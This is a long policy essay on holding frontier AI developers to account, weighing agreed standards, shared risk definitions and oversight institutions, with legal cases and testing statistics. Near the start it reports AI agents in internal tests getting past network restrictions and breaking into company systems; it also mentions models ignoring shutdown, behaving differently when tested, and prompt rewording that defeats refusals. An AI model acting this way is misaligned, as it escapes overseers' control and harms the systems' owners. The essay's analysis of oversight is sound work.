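# Holding AI developers to account: whether agreed standards, shared definitions of risk or oversight institutions must come first

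## What it takes to hold an AI developer to account

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Their own staff decide how to train and test a model and when to release it. Many researchers, legislators and executives want outsiders to be able to examine those decisions and act on the bad ones, an arrangement usually called accountability.

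Events in 2026 made the matter more pressing. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

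People who agree that an outside body should oversee AI developers still disagree about what must come first. Some say agreed safety standards, some say shared definitions of risk, and others say the body itself, with powers, funding and access to models. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what accountability consists of.

### Actor, forum and consequences

Several writers on AI have taken their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a scholar of public administration, was writing about the institutions of the European Union, and complained that people used the word for almost any political virtue, from transparency to efficiency. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor, which is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences.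 A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. An oversight body is a public or private institution whose task is to judge AI developers' conduct.

The definition yields three stages: the actor informs and explains, the forum questions and judges, and consequences may follow. Bovens also divides the same content into informing, debating and judging, with the consequences attached to the judgement. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and plans to release it next month.

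The developer first has to tell the oversight body which tests it ran, what they showed and what safeguards it has added, and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers already write much of this down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, commits it to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on risk reports and their external review. For Bovens, such documents amount to account-giving only if the developer is obliged to give them to somebody in particular. Publishing them on a website is transparency, which he regards as only a precondition of accountability because it need not lead to scrutiny by any specific forum.

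Next the body questions the developer and reaches a judgement. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may reveal more capabilities. It decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outside examiner would want to know who made that judgement, which results conflicted with it and how long the testers had. To get answers, the examiner needs access to people and the model as well as documents. The examiner must then decide whether the testing was good enough, and Bovens's definition does not provide a standard for deciding this.

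Consequences may then follow, either formal, such as a fine or an order to withhold the model, or informal, such as publicity that damages the developer's reputation. Bovens insists that sanctions be possible, even if nobody uses them, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The forum need not impose the sanctions itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices often can only expose and recommend, and rely on a parliament to apply pressure. An AI evaluator with no powers of its own could work the same way if a regulator could act on its findings.

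Without such consequences, the first two stages lose most of their point. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want a named person on every important decision at an AI company, concede that a record of names gives only answerability, and that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". Andrew Kun (2025) says in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction. The review of 122 studies in *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, found that researchers addressed this stage, enforcement and redress, less often than any other part of the subject.

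### Recognised standards and recognised authority

Two years before Bovens, the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) gave a more demanding definition in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. They asked how anyone could hold the World Bank, a multinational company or a powerful state to account without a world government. By accountability they meant that some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met their responsibilities in light of those standards, and impose sanctions if they have not.

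This presupposes, they add, a general recognition that the standards in force are legitimate, and that one party has legitimate authority to exercise its powers and the other to call it to account. Accountability requires information and sanctions, but they are not enough without this recognition. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi apply the point to AI in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*. They list "according to what?" as a separate question from "to whom?", and say that recognising a forum's authority is not enough if nobody recognises its standards.

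The dispute about AI oversight follows the two halves of Grant and Keohane's condition. Those who want standards settled first worry about the first half, because a body without an agreed measure can question a developer but has no grounds for a verdict that the developer must respect. The call for a shared account of the risks reflects the same worry, since people have to identify a harm before they can write a standard to guard against it. Those who would build the institution first worry about the second half, because even the best standard achieves little while nobody has a recognised right to demand answers and punish bad ones.

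Kun's historical example, Magna Carta (1215), contained both standards and a body to enforce them. It set down liberties that the king of England had to respect, and its clause 61 had the barons elect twenty-five of their number to enforce them. Four of the twenty-five could take a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of armed force.

Grant and Keohane's definition requires both kinds of recognition to be present when accountability operates, but either could have come first, and they set no threshold for how general "general recognition" has to be. The standards also don't have to be technical or even written. In the late 1990s, activists attacked Nike for using contractors that ran sweatshops. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but it was held to widely shared expectations about the treatment of workers. This gives some support to the institution-first side,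 because an oversight body could begin from expectations that most people already share. However, Grant and Keohane expect unlegalised standards to work mainly through reputation and peer pressure, and an order to withhold a product worth billions would probably need a firmer basis.

Who has the authority to hold AI developers to account is no easier to settle. Grant and Keohane distinguish two grounds for calling the powerful to account: having entrusted them with their power, or being affected by what they do. They observe that nobody entrusted multinational firms with power over the world's population. The same is true of AI developers. The people affected by a widely used model live in almost every country and have no common institution through which to act. A government can claim authority over companies within its jurisdiction, but that still leaves out most of those people.

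The two definitions also differ on timing. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability always works after the fact, by exposing, judging and punishing what someone has done. They class a veto as a check or balance, which restrains power in a different way. Bovens counts a forum's power to block a decision among the possible consequences of being held to account. A rule that lets a regulator stop an AI release would therefore be accountability for Bovens but not for Grant and Keohane. The difference is smaller in practice, because a developer has already finished its testing when it proposes a release, and an outsider can judge that testing. All three scholars also accept that the prospect of a bad verdict changes behaviour beforehand.

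### Standards for outcomes, processes and disclosure

A safety standard is a stated requirement that a developer's conduct or model either meets or fails. Putting standards first requires more or less agreement depending on what the standard measures.

An outcome standard sets a result that a system must achieve. In aviation, the best-known figure is 10⁻⁹, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes an equivalent for AI, in which public authorities would choose an acceptable failure rate, δ, for high-risk categories of AI, and a system would have to be shown to meet that rate before deployment. No major jurisdiction has chosen such a rate, and almost no existing AI standards are outcome standards.

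A process duty requires a developer to assess its risks, write a plan and follow it, but sets no fixed safety result. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied such duties in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, where firms had to plan towards a public goal but could choose how to reach it. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI needs process duties too. To write a fixed rule, a regulator must know in advance which actions or results are right, and AI has too many uses and changes too fast for that. In their example, a ban on racial data does not stop a model from discriminating by zip code. They make an exception for narrow tools such as AI-assisted brakes, which regulators can put through the same test as any other brake.

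The objection to process duties is that a developer can satisfy them on paper. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a regulator under the EU's AI Act can confirm that testing took place and that the documents are complete without judging quality.

A disclosure standard demands even less, because a developer fails it only by withholding or misstating the facts it must publish. These standards often cover the safety framework, a document in which the developer says which risks it tracks and what it will do as they grow. Disclosure gains some force when a law, such as California's SB 53, holds a company to what it has published. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the published frameworks looked more like tools to help a company experiment with managing risk than like commitments for outsiders to enforce.

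A person could think it hopeless to wait for an agreed failure rate for general-purpose models but reasonable to wait a few months for agreement on which test results developers must publish.

### Risk definitions, taxonomies and thresholds

Arguments about "agreeing on the risks" run together three things that people can agree on separately.

A risk definition states one harm to be prevented, precisely enough that two people would recognise the same cases. OpenAI defines loss of control as risks from the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including cases where a model acts on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. The part about crimes is fairly precise, since courts have long practice in recognising theft. But two careful readers could disagree about whether a model that ignores a shutdown command once in ten thousand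 trials can be "reliably" shut down. Definitions can also vary within one company, and OpenAI warns that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the document it wrote for regulators.

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of such definitions for many parties to use. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published the Generative AI Profile, a taxonomy of twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. They include confabulation (confident false statements) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two governments could adopt the whole list and still disagree about which risks matter most.

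A threshold is the level of a capability, failure rate or harm at which a duty begins. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two, "High" and "Critical", each tied to specific commitments. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

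OpenAI acted on this threshold in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses, including in training. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. The threshold did prompt action before release, but OpenAI had written it, judged the evidence and chosen the response. In Bovens's terms, there was an actor and an explanation, but no forum that could overrule the company.

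Some thresholds are simpler to apply. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). An outsider can check a count of operations more easily than a claim about capability, though the count is only a rough proxy for danger.

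### Who oversees developers in December 2026

No single body holds AI developers to account. The EU's AI Act imposes duties backed by fines, and California has SB 53. American federal oversight relies on promises. Reuters reported this month that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December under a voluntary White House accord. Developers also have their own frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Companies bring in outside evaluators too, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give some of them the kind of access that employees have. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that such evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

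Critics of these arrangements give three answers to what must come first. The standards-first answer is that an outside body cannot judge developers fairly, or enforce its judgements, until there are agreed standards of acceptable conduct. Others reply that nobody can write those standards until the parties agree on how to define the harms they want to prevent. The institution-first answer is to set up the body now, with powers, funding and access to models, and let it work out standards and definitions as it deals with real cases.

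## The case for agreeing on standards first

A safety standard for an AI developer usually has two parts, a triggering condition, often a threshold of capability or training computation, and an obligation that the developer must meet once the condition is reached. For example, a standard could require a developer to pass an outside security audit before releasing a model that can copy itself to new machines and earn enough money to pay for its own computing.

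A standard's trigger and its obligation can each be precise or vague. The trigger might be a direct test of what the model can do, which is slow and expensive because testers have to work hard to bring out its abilities, or a stand-in such as the number of operations used in training. The obligation might be a fixed act, like waiting a month, or a loose one, like giving a regulator a convincing argument that the model is safe. If the obligation is loose, people can agree on the wording of a standard and still leave nearly everything to the regulator's judgement when the time comes.

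People who want standards first tend to rely on some version of this argument:

1. To hold someone to account is to judge their conduct against a standard.
2. Unless they could have known the standard beforehand, the judgement is unfair and they will not accept it.
3. A safety standard must name the risk it is there to reduce.
4. So people must settle the standards, and the risks they name, before oversight can work.

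Parts of this case appear throughout the writing on AI audits. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professional auditors who follow established standards. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which reports the views of a Japanese study group, calls for a common definition of fairness before anyone audits a system for it.

"Settle" in the conclusion could mean three things. It could mean that a standard must exist by the time anyone gives a verdict, a point of logic that premise 1 is enough to support. It could mean that developers must be able to know the standard when they act, a point about fairness that needs premise 2. Or it could mean that developers must have agreed to the standard themselves. Only the last few words of premise 2 support this political claim, and only if people never accept judgement by a standard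 they did not choose. In all three cases, premise 3 adds that the standard must concern a particular risk.

### Passing and failing a test

A verdict on an AI developer needs some standard, because anyone who calls the developer's testing inadequate is comparing it with some idea of adequate testing. A small calculation shows how much the verdict depends on that idea.

Suppose a tester gives a model n requests for help with making a chemical weapon, and the model refuses every one. This doesn't prove that it will always refuse. If the model's true failure rate were δ, the chance of n refusals in a row would be (1 − δ)ⁿ. The tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below δ once that chance is 5% or less, which happens when

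n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ).

The tester needs 299 trials for δ = 0.01, or one failure in a hundred, and 2,995 for δ = 0.001. The number is about 3 divided by δ.

Now suppose the tester stops after 500 refusals in a row. That supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. The tester can't call this a pass or a fail until someone sets the acceptable rate, δ. If δ is one in a hundred, the model passes comfortably, but if it is one in a thousand, 500 refusals are too few, because a model that failed exactly that often would still have a 61% chance of refusing all 500 times.

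Someone also has to choose the confidence level and decide what happens after a failure. Supporting the 1% claim takes 299 trials without a failure at 95% confidence, or 459 at 99%. If there is one failure, 95% confidence takes 473 trials. A developer that may extend the test whenever it likes can keep running trials until it passes, and the result then no longer supports the claim at 95% confidence.

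In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose that the public authority set two quantities before any testing begins. The first, δ, is the highest acceptable failure rate. The second, ε, is the range of variation within which the system must keep behaving properly, such as changes in the phrasing of a prompt or glare on a camera lens. Statistical tools then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

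Levy and Perl argue that engineering alone cannot determine δ, the acceptable rate of failure. A test may show that a system fails once in two thousand uses, but not whether people should accept that rate. They compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for faster travel. For the same reason, they would not leave the choice to the developer, whose own view of an acceptable rate would then stay hidden in its decisions about training and release.

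All this supports premise 1 but fits poorly with the conclusion that standards come before institutions. The scheme needs an authority with the standing to choose δ, and Levy and Perl leave open how that authority should choose it. They add that uses such as emergency medical triage have no accident record or social consensus to draw on, so public deliberation would have to produce a consensus. Somebody would have to organise that deliberation before there was any δ to enforce.

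The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the model will meet in use. Tests of language models often break both assumptions. A model tends to pass or fail all the rewordings of a question together. If a tester's 300 trials are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the result is always the same for all ten wordings, the tester has only 30 independent trials. The tester can then claim only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, rather than below 1%. A model that can tell a test from real use may also behave differently in the two.

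A further problem is that the tools Levy and Perl use treat failures as random events and exclude deliberate attacks. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer keeps rewording the request until it works, then may pass the wording on to others, so the failures that matter most are not random. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the tools' statistical assumptions often fail for language models. They also cite research in which small changes to a prompt's form made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

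Their worked example is an automatic braking system for cars, where the inputs are camera images and a failure is easy to recognise. For a general-purpose model and a determined attacker, nobody yet has a comparable way to verify a very low failure rate (δ). Waiting for an agreed and testable rate could therefore take a long time. Premise 1 doesn't require such a rate, though, because a stated duty to run certain tests and report the results is also a standard that a developer can meet or fail.

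### Audits without criteria

If outsiders start auditing before there are standards, they may do more harm than good. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use the term "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the worry that a company will get credit for submitting to scrutiny it could not fail. *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022) covers laws that require audits of algorithms. Goodman and Trehu argue that such audits will not make companies and public agencies answer for harm until people use the word "audit" to mean the same thing and audit standards are adequate and well understood.

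In the case of the 500 refusals, this could happen without anyone lying. The developer could announce that an outside auditor had tried 500 times to get the model's help with a chemical weapon and been refused every time. Most readers would think the model was safe, although nobody had decided whether 500 trials were enough or what failure rate was tolerable.

Audits can also differ in what they cover. Ema and colleagues point out that in a voluntary audit the auditor has to plan its purpose, scope and timing. One auditor might examine a system's training data and outside software, while another looks only at the finished system. The audit might also take place during development or after release. Ema and colleagues say AI audits are difficult partly because people have mismatched expectations about how much assurance an audit offers, and partly because performance standards are hard to set.

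Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) write in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current efforts to develop audit standards are insufficient and "can be actively harmful". They think that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing", and that external audits are better but need credible standards.

These are mostly arguments about what could go wrong, and they make a weaker case than they may seem to. An auditor gives no false assurance by reporting that the model refused 500 requests, that this supports a failure rate below 0.6%, and that nobody tested it against skilled attackers. The auditor needed criteria and had to publish them, but the rest of the field didn't have to agree to them first. Some findings also need very few criteria. If an auditor discovers that a former employee can still download a model, the company can't easily reply that nobody had agreed on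 a security standard.

Ema and colleagues list weak institutional design as a separate obstacle to AI audits, and the first of their three recommendations is to improve it.

### Reasonable care and the missing radios

Courts have long judged people without a detailed standard agreed beforehand. A negligence case turns on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a judge or jury often decides what that required only after the accident. If this is fair to doctors and shipowners, it is hard to see why AI developers should be exempt until experts have written a standard for them.

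The best-known American example concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The government's weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day. According to the Southern District of New York's *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the owners of the lost coal argued at trial that the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no effective radio sets to receive the forecasts.

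No law required tugs to carry a radio receiver. The statute on ships' radios dealt with transmitters, which were for calling for help. Supplying receivers was not a general custom in the trade either, since only one towing line did so. The crews of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had brought their own receivers, but these were out of order.

On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what careful people in a trade already do. But he wrote that a trade "never may set its own tests", because the whole trade may have been slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts "must in the end say what is required".

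Hand had grounds for requiring a receiver. It was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it warned crews of dangers they could learn about in no other way. Tugs pulling a half-mile string of heavy barges could barely manoeuvre, so they needed the warning more than most ships. Hand also had unusually good evidence of what careful people would have done. Four other tows had taken shelter that day after a milder forecast than the one the two tugs missed, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same if he had heard it.

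Later courts relied on Hand's ruling. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The court overrode a settled professional practice, which went further than *The T.J. Hooper*. In that earlier case, some in the trade had radios and some did not, and Hand noted that he did not need to hesitate in such a situation.

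The case shows that people can be judged by a standard they never agreed to, since the tug owner had made no agreement about radios. A court could likewise find an AI developer careless for leaving out a cheap and effective safeguard, even if all its competitors left it out too.

The case doesn't refute premise 1, because "reasonable care" is itself a standard, although a vague one. It supports both sides on fairness. The owner knew that the law required him to take care, but nobody had told him that this included having a working radio. Hand in effect expected him to work it out, which was not asking much when receivers were cheap and forecasts were broadcast twice a day. Developers would find it harder to work out what care requires, because AI researchers disagree about which safeguards work. A court would also find few undisputed examples of prudence comparable to the four tows in the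 harbour.

American discrimination law offers another way to judge without a fixed threshold. Under the "80% rule", its best-known numerical test, a hiring process looks suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* that this is only a rule of thumb. Courts instead hear from each side in turn. A worker shows that a practice harms one group more than others, the employer explains why the business needs it, and the worker may then point to another practice that would meet the need with less harm.

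A court or regulator could ask an AI developer similar questions, such as why it released the model with one safeguard and not another. But Grabowicz and colleagues say workers hardly ever succeed at the last step because they don't know what the alternatives are. The researchers therefore want a public register in which developers report the same measures for every high-risk system with the same purpose. Some agreement on what to measure would make case-by-case judgement work better, even without an agreed passing score.

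### Fixing the rules before or after

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow asks when lawmakers should spell out what a law requires before people act and when they should leave it until afterwards. He calls a law whose content is fixed beforehand a "rule" and one whose content a court supplies later a "standard". In his terms, a detailed AI safety standard is a rule, while "take reasonable care" is a standard. To avoid confusion, "open-ended duty" is used here for a standard in Kaplow's sense.

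Kaplow compares the costs of rules and open-ended duties. A rule usually costs more to create, because officials must study the problem and decide the details in advance. An open-ended duty costs more after it is adopted, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what it will turn out to mean, and the court has to work it out again in each case. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented to illustrate this for AI releases.

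| | Detailed rule | Open-ended duty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | 12 | 2 |
| Developer works out what it requires, per release | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Oversight body or court judges compliance, average per release | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Total for 10 releases | 13.2 | 8.2 |
| Total for 20 releases | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Total for 100 releases | 24 | 64 |

The rule costs 10 million more to write but saves half a million on each release, so it recovers the extra cost after 20 releases. The case for answering a question in advance is stronger the more often that question will come up.

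That case would be weaker if new ways of building models made the rule useless after every 15 releases, because the regulator would have to pay the 12 million again before savings from the previous version had covered its cost. Over 60 releases, the rule would cost about 55 million and the open-ended duty about 39 million.

Only a handful of companies release frontier models, and each release tends to raise new questions about what the model can do, so an open-ended duty may suit the decision to release. Other duties, such as reporting a security breach or keeping records of tests, come up constantly and look much the same each time. Settling the details of these duties early makes sense and is probably easier.

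Kaplow also considers how each kind of law affects behaviour. People are more likely to comply with a rule because they can find out cheaply what it requires. With an open-ended duty they may have to guess, and some will guess wrongly. This is the practical side of the fairness point in premise 2, and it matters most for small firms with little money for legal advice. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford legal advice, but lawyers can't tell them which precautions a court will demand if technical experts don't know which ones work.

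The comparison leaves out some things that matter for AI. Developers know more than courts about what a precaution would cost, and an open-ended duty gives them a reason to exaggerate it. The severity of the first accident also matters. Hand ruled in 1932, more than four years after the barges sank. Money can replace a cargo of coal, and the ruling put other tug owners on notice about radios. An AI developer could replace its models several times in four years, and no later ruling would make up for a catastrophe.

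That is a good reason to act before the harm, but acting early doesn't always require detailed rules. An official could apply an open-ended duty by examining a model before release and telling the developer what to fix. The developer would then learn what the duty meant in time to comply, which removes much of the unfairness. The objection to unannounced standards is strongest when the penalty is a large fine for something already done.

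An early rule also doesn't have to be precise. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the question of how detailed a law is from the question of when someone supplies the detail. A rule based on training computation is early but crude, so it will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A court's decision about a single accident comes late but can consider every detail. Advocates of standards first therefore have to show both that the content should come early and that early content would be good enough to use.

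### Whether developers have to agree

Many of the people who most want standards do not want developers to have the final word on them. Manheim and colleagues say that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts, and they propose a standing board instead. In their preprint, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), they argue that AI should copy both the audits used in fields such as aviation and accounting and the way those fields create their audit standards. Grabowicz and colleagues likewise prefer a public office to an industry-run consortium, because business priorities do not always match the public interest. They would have the office define the measures with other standards bodies and let companies run the automated tests.

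Grant and Keohane make accountability conditional on general recognition that the standards are legitimate. This does not give developers a veto, because a standard can be widely recognised as legitimate over the objections of the companies it binds. A standard that every developer was happy to sign might even be suspect, since competitors can most easily agree on what they already do.

Developers' knowledge is harder to do without. Levy and Perl propose that regulators and developers work out ε together, because both know something about the conditions in which people will use a system. A standard that ignored how companies build models could easily require a test that nobody can run or that every model passes. Regulators can consult developers without needing their consent, although a company that controls the information has some power to slow the work.

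Where no law applies, a standard does need the developer's consent. A company that makes a voluntary commitment is bound only by what it has accepted, and it can refuse a demanding version. The political claim is true in those circumstances because no one has the legal authority to impose a standard. A government with the power to fine a developer or block a release can impose one without the developer's agreement, as Hand's court did to the tug owner.

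Premise 3 raises a difficulty that comes before any of these choices. In the chemical weapons test, someone had to decide what counted as a failure. A model might refuse to give a recipe but correct a mistake in one that the user supplied, or explain a step that is also in chemistry textbooks. Two careful graders could read the same 500 answers, and one might find no failures while the other found several. They could then disagree about whether the model had passed, even if they agreed exactly on δ.

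## The case for starting from a shared definition of the risks

Some people see disagreements like the one between the two graders as the main obstacle to AI oversight. If a developer, an auditor and a regulator mean different things by "risk" and "safety", they can sign the same standard and expect different things from it. A new oversight body would have the same problem, since its founders would disagree about what it should prevent. On this view, people should first agree on the harms, usually by drawing up a risk taxonomy.

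*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants discussed a similar idea at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of meetings on international AI policy. They were discussing a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*, which argues that shared frameworks are needed before rules can be coherent across countries, sectors and supply chains. Participants wanted common definitions of terms whose meanings shift, such as "safety" and "security", and an agreed line between a near miss and a failure. Without that line, two companies with the same safety record could report very different numbers of incidents.

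### What companies mean by risk

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The trade press has credited the study's Oxford researchers with a call for a "shared language of risk", a phrase quoted in PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards*, but the phrase does not appear in the study.

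AI companies mostly leave their definition of risk unstated. OpenAI is an exception, as it refers to "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. The companies also set their thresholds differently. Some have one for each kind of risk and others have several. Even within one company, it is unclear whether a given level means the same amount of danger for cyberattacks as for biological weapons.

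International standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the standard for medical devices defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The chance of missing a sales target could count as a risk under the first definition but not the second.

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. A follow-up paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), reports that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and a competitor's model. Suppose a company allows each new model to be at most 10% riskier than the last. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times what it was at the start, although every release obeyed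 the rule. If the company had applied the 10% limit to a fixed starting point, the second release could have broken it.

This is good evidence that companies' risk claims are hard to compare, but it doesn't show that any attempt at oversight has failed for that reason. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards make developers state their definition and baseline, justify their thresholds, and link them to the likelihood and severity of harm. They don't ask everyone to adopt the same list of risks. With this information, an outsider could see where two companies differ even if the companies never agreed.

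### What governments mean by safety

The United States, the European Union and China all say they want AI to be safe, but *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) argues that they are regulating different things under that name. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability". They think international coordination fails because governments are not regulating the same thing, rather than because they hold different values.

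Their evidence comes from official policy texts of 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used semantic network analysis, which treats the words that appear near a term as a clue to its meaning. A program first joins fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, then moves a 15-term window through the text and records which terms appear in it together.

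Common words often meet by chance, so the program scores each pair x and y against what chance would produce:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y).

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that the two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always appear together. For example, if "safety" is in 100 out of 1,000 windows, "health" is in 50, and both are in 25, the score is 0.44, because the terms would appear together in only 5 windows by chance.

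Guo and Zhang linked the high-scoring terms into a network. They took the terms with the most links to be what a government sees as the problem, and the terms linked to other influential terms to show how the government acts on it.

| | Most connected term | Most influential terms | Closest neighbours of "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk | conformity assessment, notified body | health (0.52), security (0.32) |
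| United States | risk | education, employment, finance | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China | *anquan* (safety or security) | generated content, labelling | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable in each sector, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

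The European result on "safety" is based on plenty of text, with "health" appearing 83 times and sharing 715 windows with "safety", but the American result is based on almost no text. An isolated word falls into 15 windows as the program slides past it, so "employment", which appears 16 times, is in 240. "Robustness" and "reliability" are in 15 windows each, so each apparently occurs once in the American texts. "Finance" occurs six times. Biden's order is also no longer in force, since the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025.

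The contrast may come partly from comparing different kinds of document. A law on product safety will mention conformity assessment whoever writes it, and an order to federal agencies will mention education and employment. Comparing the same kind of document across governments, or different kinds from one government, would help separate the effect of document type from differences between governments. Guo and Zhang report neither comparison and give no complete list of their texts.

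Their claim about why coordination fails goes well beyond what their method can show. They measured neither governments' values nor the success of any attempt to coordinate, so they can't say which of the two explanations is right. They acknowledge that officials may not act as policy texts suggest. The study supports the more modest conclusion that "safety" appears alongside different terms in different governments' texts, with the clearest evidence coming from Europe.

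Other observers are more hopeful. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought governments differed more in language and infrastructure than in goals. If so, common definitions would solve much of the problem. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that the two countries already share a list of the gravest dangers, and that international regimes usually grow out of narrow, practical efforts to reduce risk. Governments may well disagree about a word as broad as "safety" while agreeing that nobody should use AI to start an epidemic. In that case, a short list of specific harms would be a better starting point than a general definition.

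### Why many enforcers need one definition of a breach

A more theoretical argument for shared definitions comes from a model of law by the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In *What is Law?* (2012), they asked how people could enforce rules without a state to punish offenders.

In their model, one seller trades repeatedly with two buyers, A and B. To use invented numbers, each buyer pays 10 in advance for goods worth 20, and the seller spends 6 to deliver them properly. Sometimes the seller can save that 6 by sending one buyer something worthless. Everyone values money received next period at 90% of the same amount today.

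If the seller cheats A and A refuses to buy in the next period, the seller loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6 today, but is still better off for having cheated. If B also refuses to buy, the loss is 7.2 and cheating no longer pays. Deterring the seller therefore requires B to punish it for cheating A.

Buyer B may not know that the seller has wronged buyer A. A might run a factory with no spare stock, where a delivery four days late is worthless, while B thinks a four-day delay is normal. The seller can't predict A's judgement either, so the threat of a boycott can't deter it from conduct it doesn't know will trigger one. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not, using reasoning that everyone can follow. The buyers then boycott any seller whose conduct it classifies as wrongful.

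B also needs a reason to bear the cost of a boycott. If the seller has a one in four chance each period of being able to cheat B, and always does so when it can, B's expected profit from buying is 0.75 × 20 − 10 = 5. B gives that up for one period if it boycotts. But if B keeps buying, A and the seller will conclude that B no longer supports the system, and B will lose the protection that the threat of a boycott gives it. Full protection would save B an average of 5 in every later period, worth 45 today. If the institution recognises only a fraction r of what B considers cheating, protection is worth 45r, and the boycott pays as long as r is more than one ninth. B would need a higher r if it doubted that A would join in.

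The low figure of one ninth depends on the invented numbers, but more generally, people can have good reason to enforce a shared classification that only roughly matches their own views. A government could support a list of AI risks that left out some of its concerns, provided the list covered enough of them and others would act on it.

AI developers also face many possible enforcers, including customers, insurers, cloud companies and several governments. One customer's refusal to buy may not matter much to a large developer, but refusals by many could. These enforcers will not act together if some consider a failed safety test a breach and others consider it a routine result.

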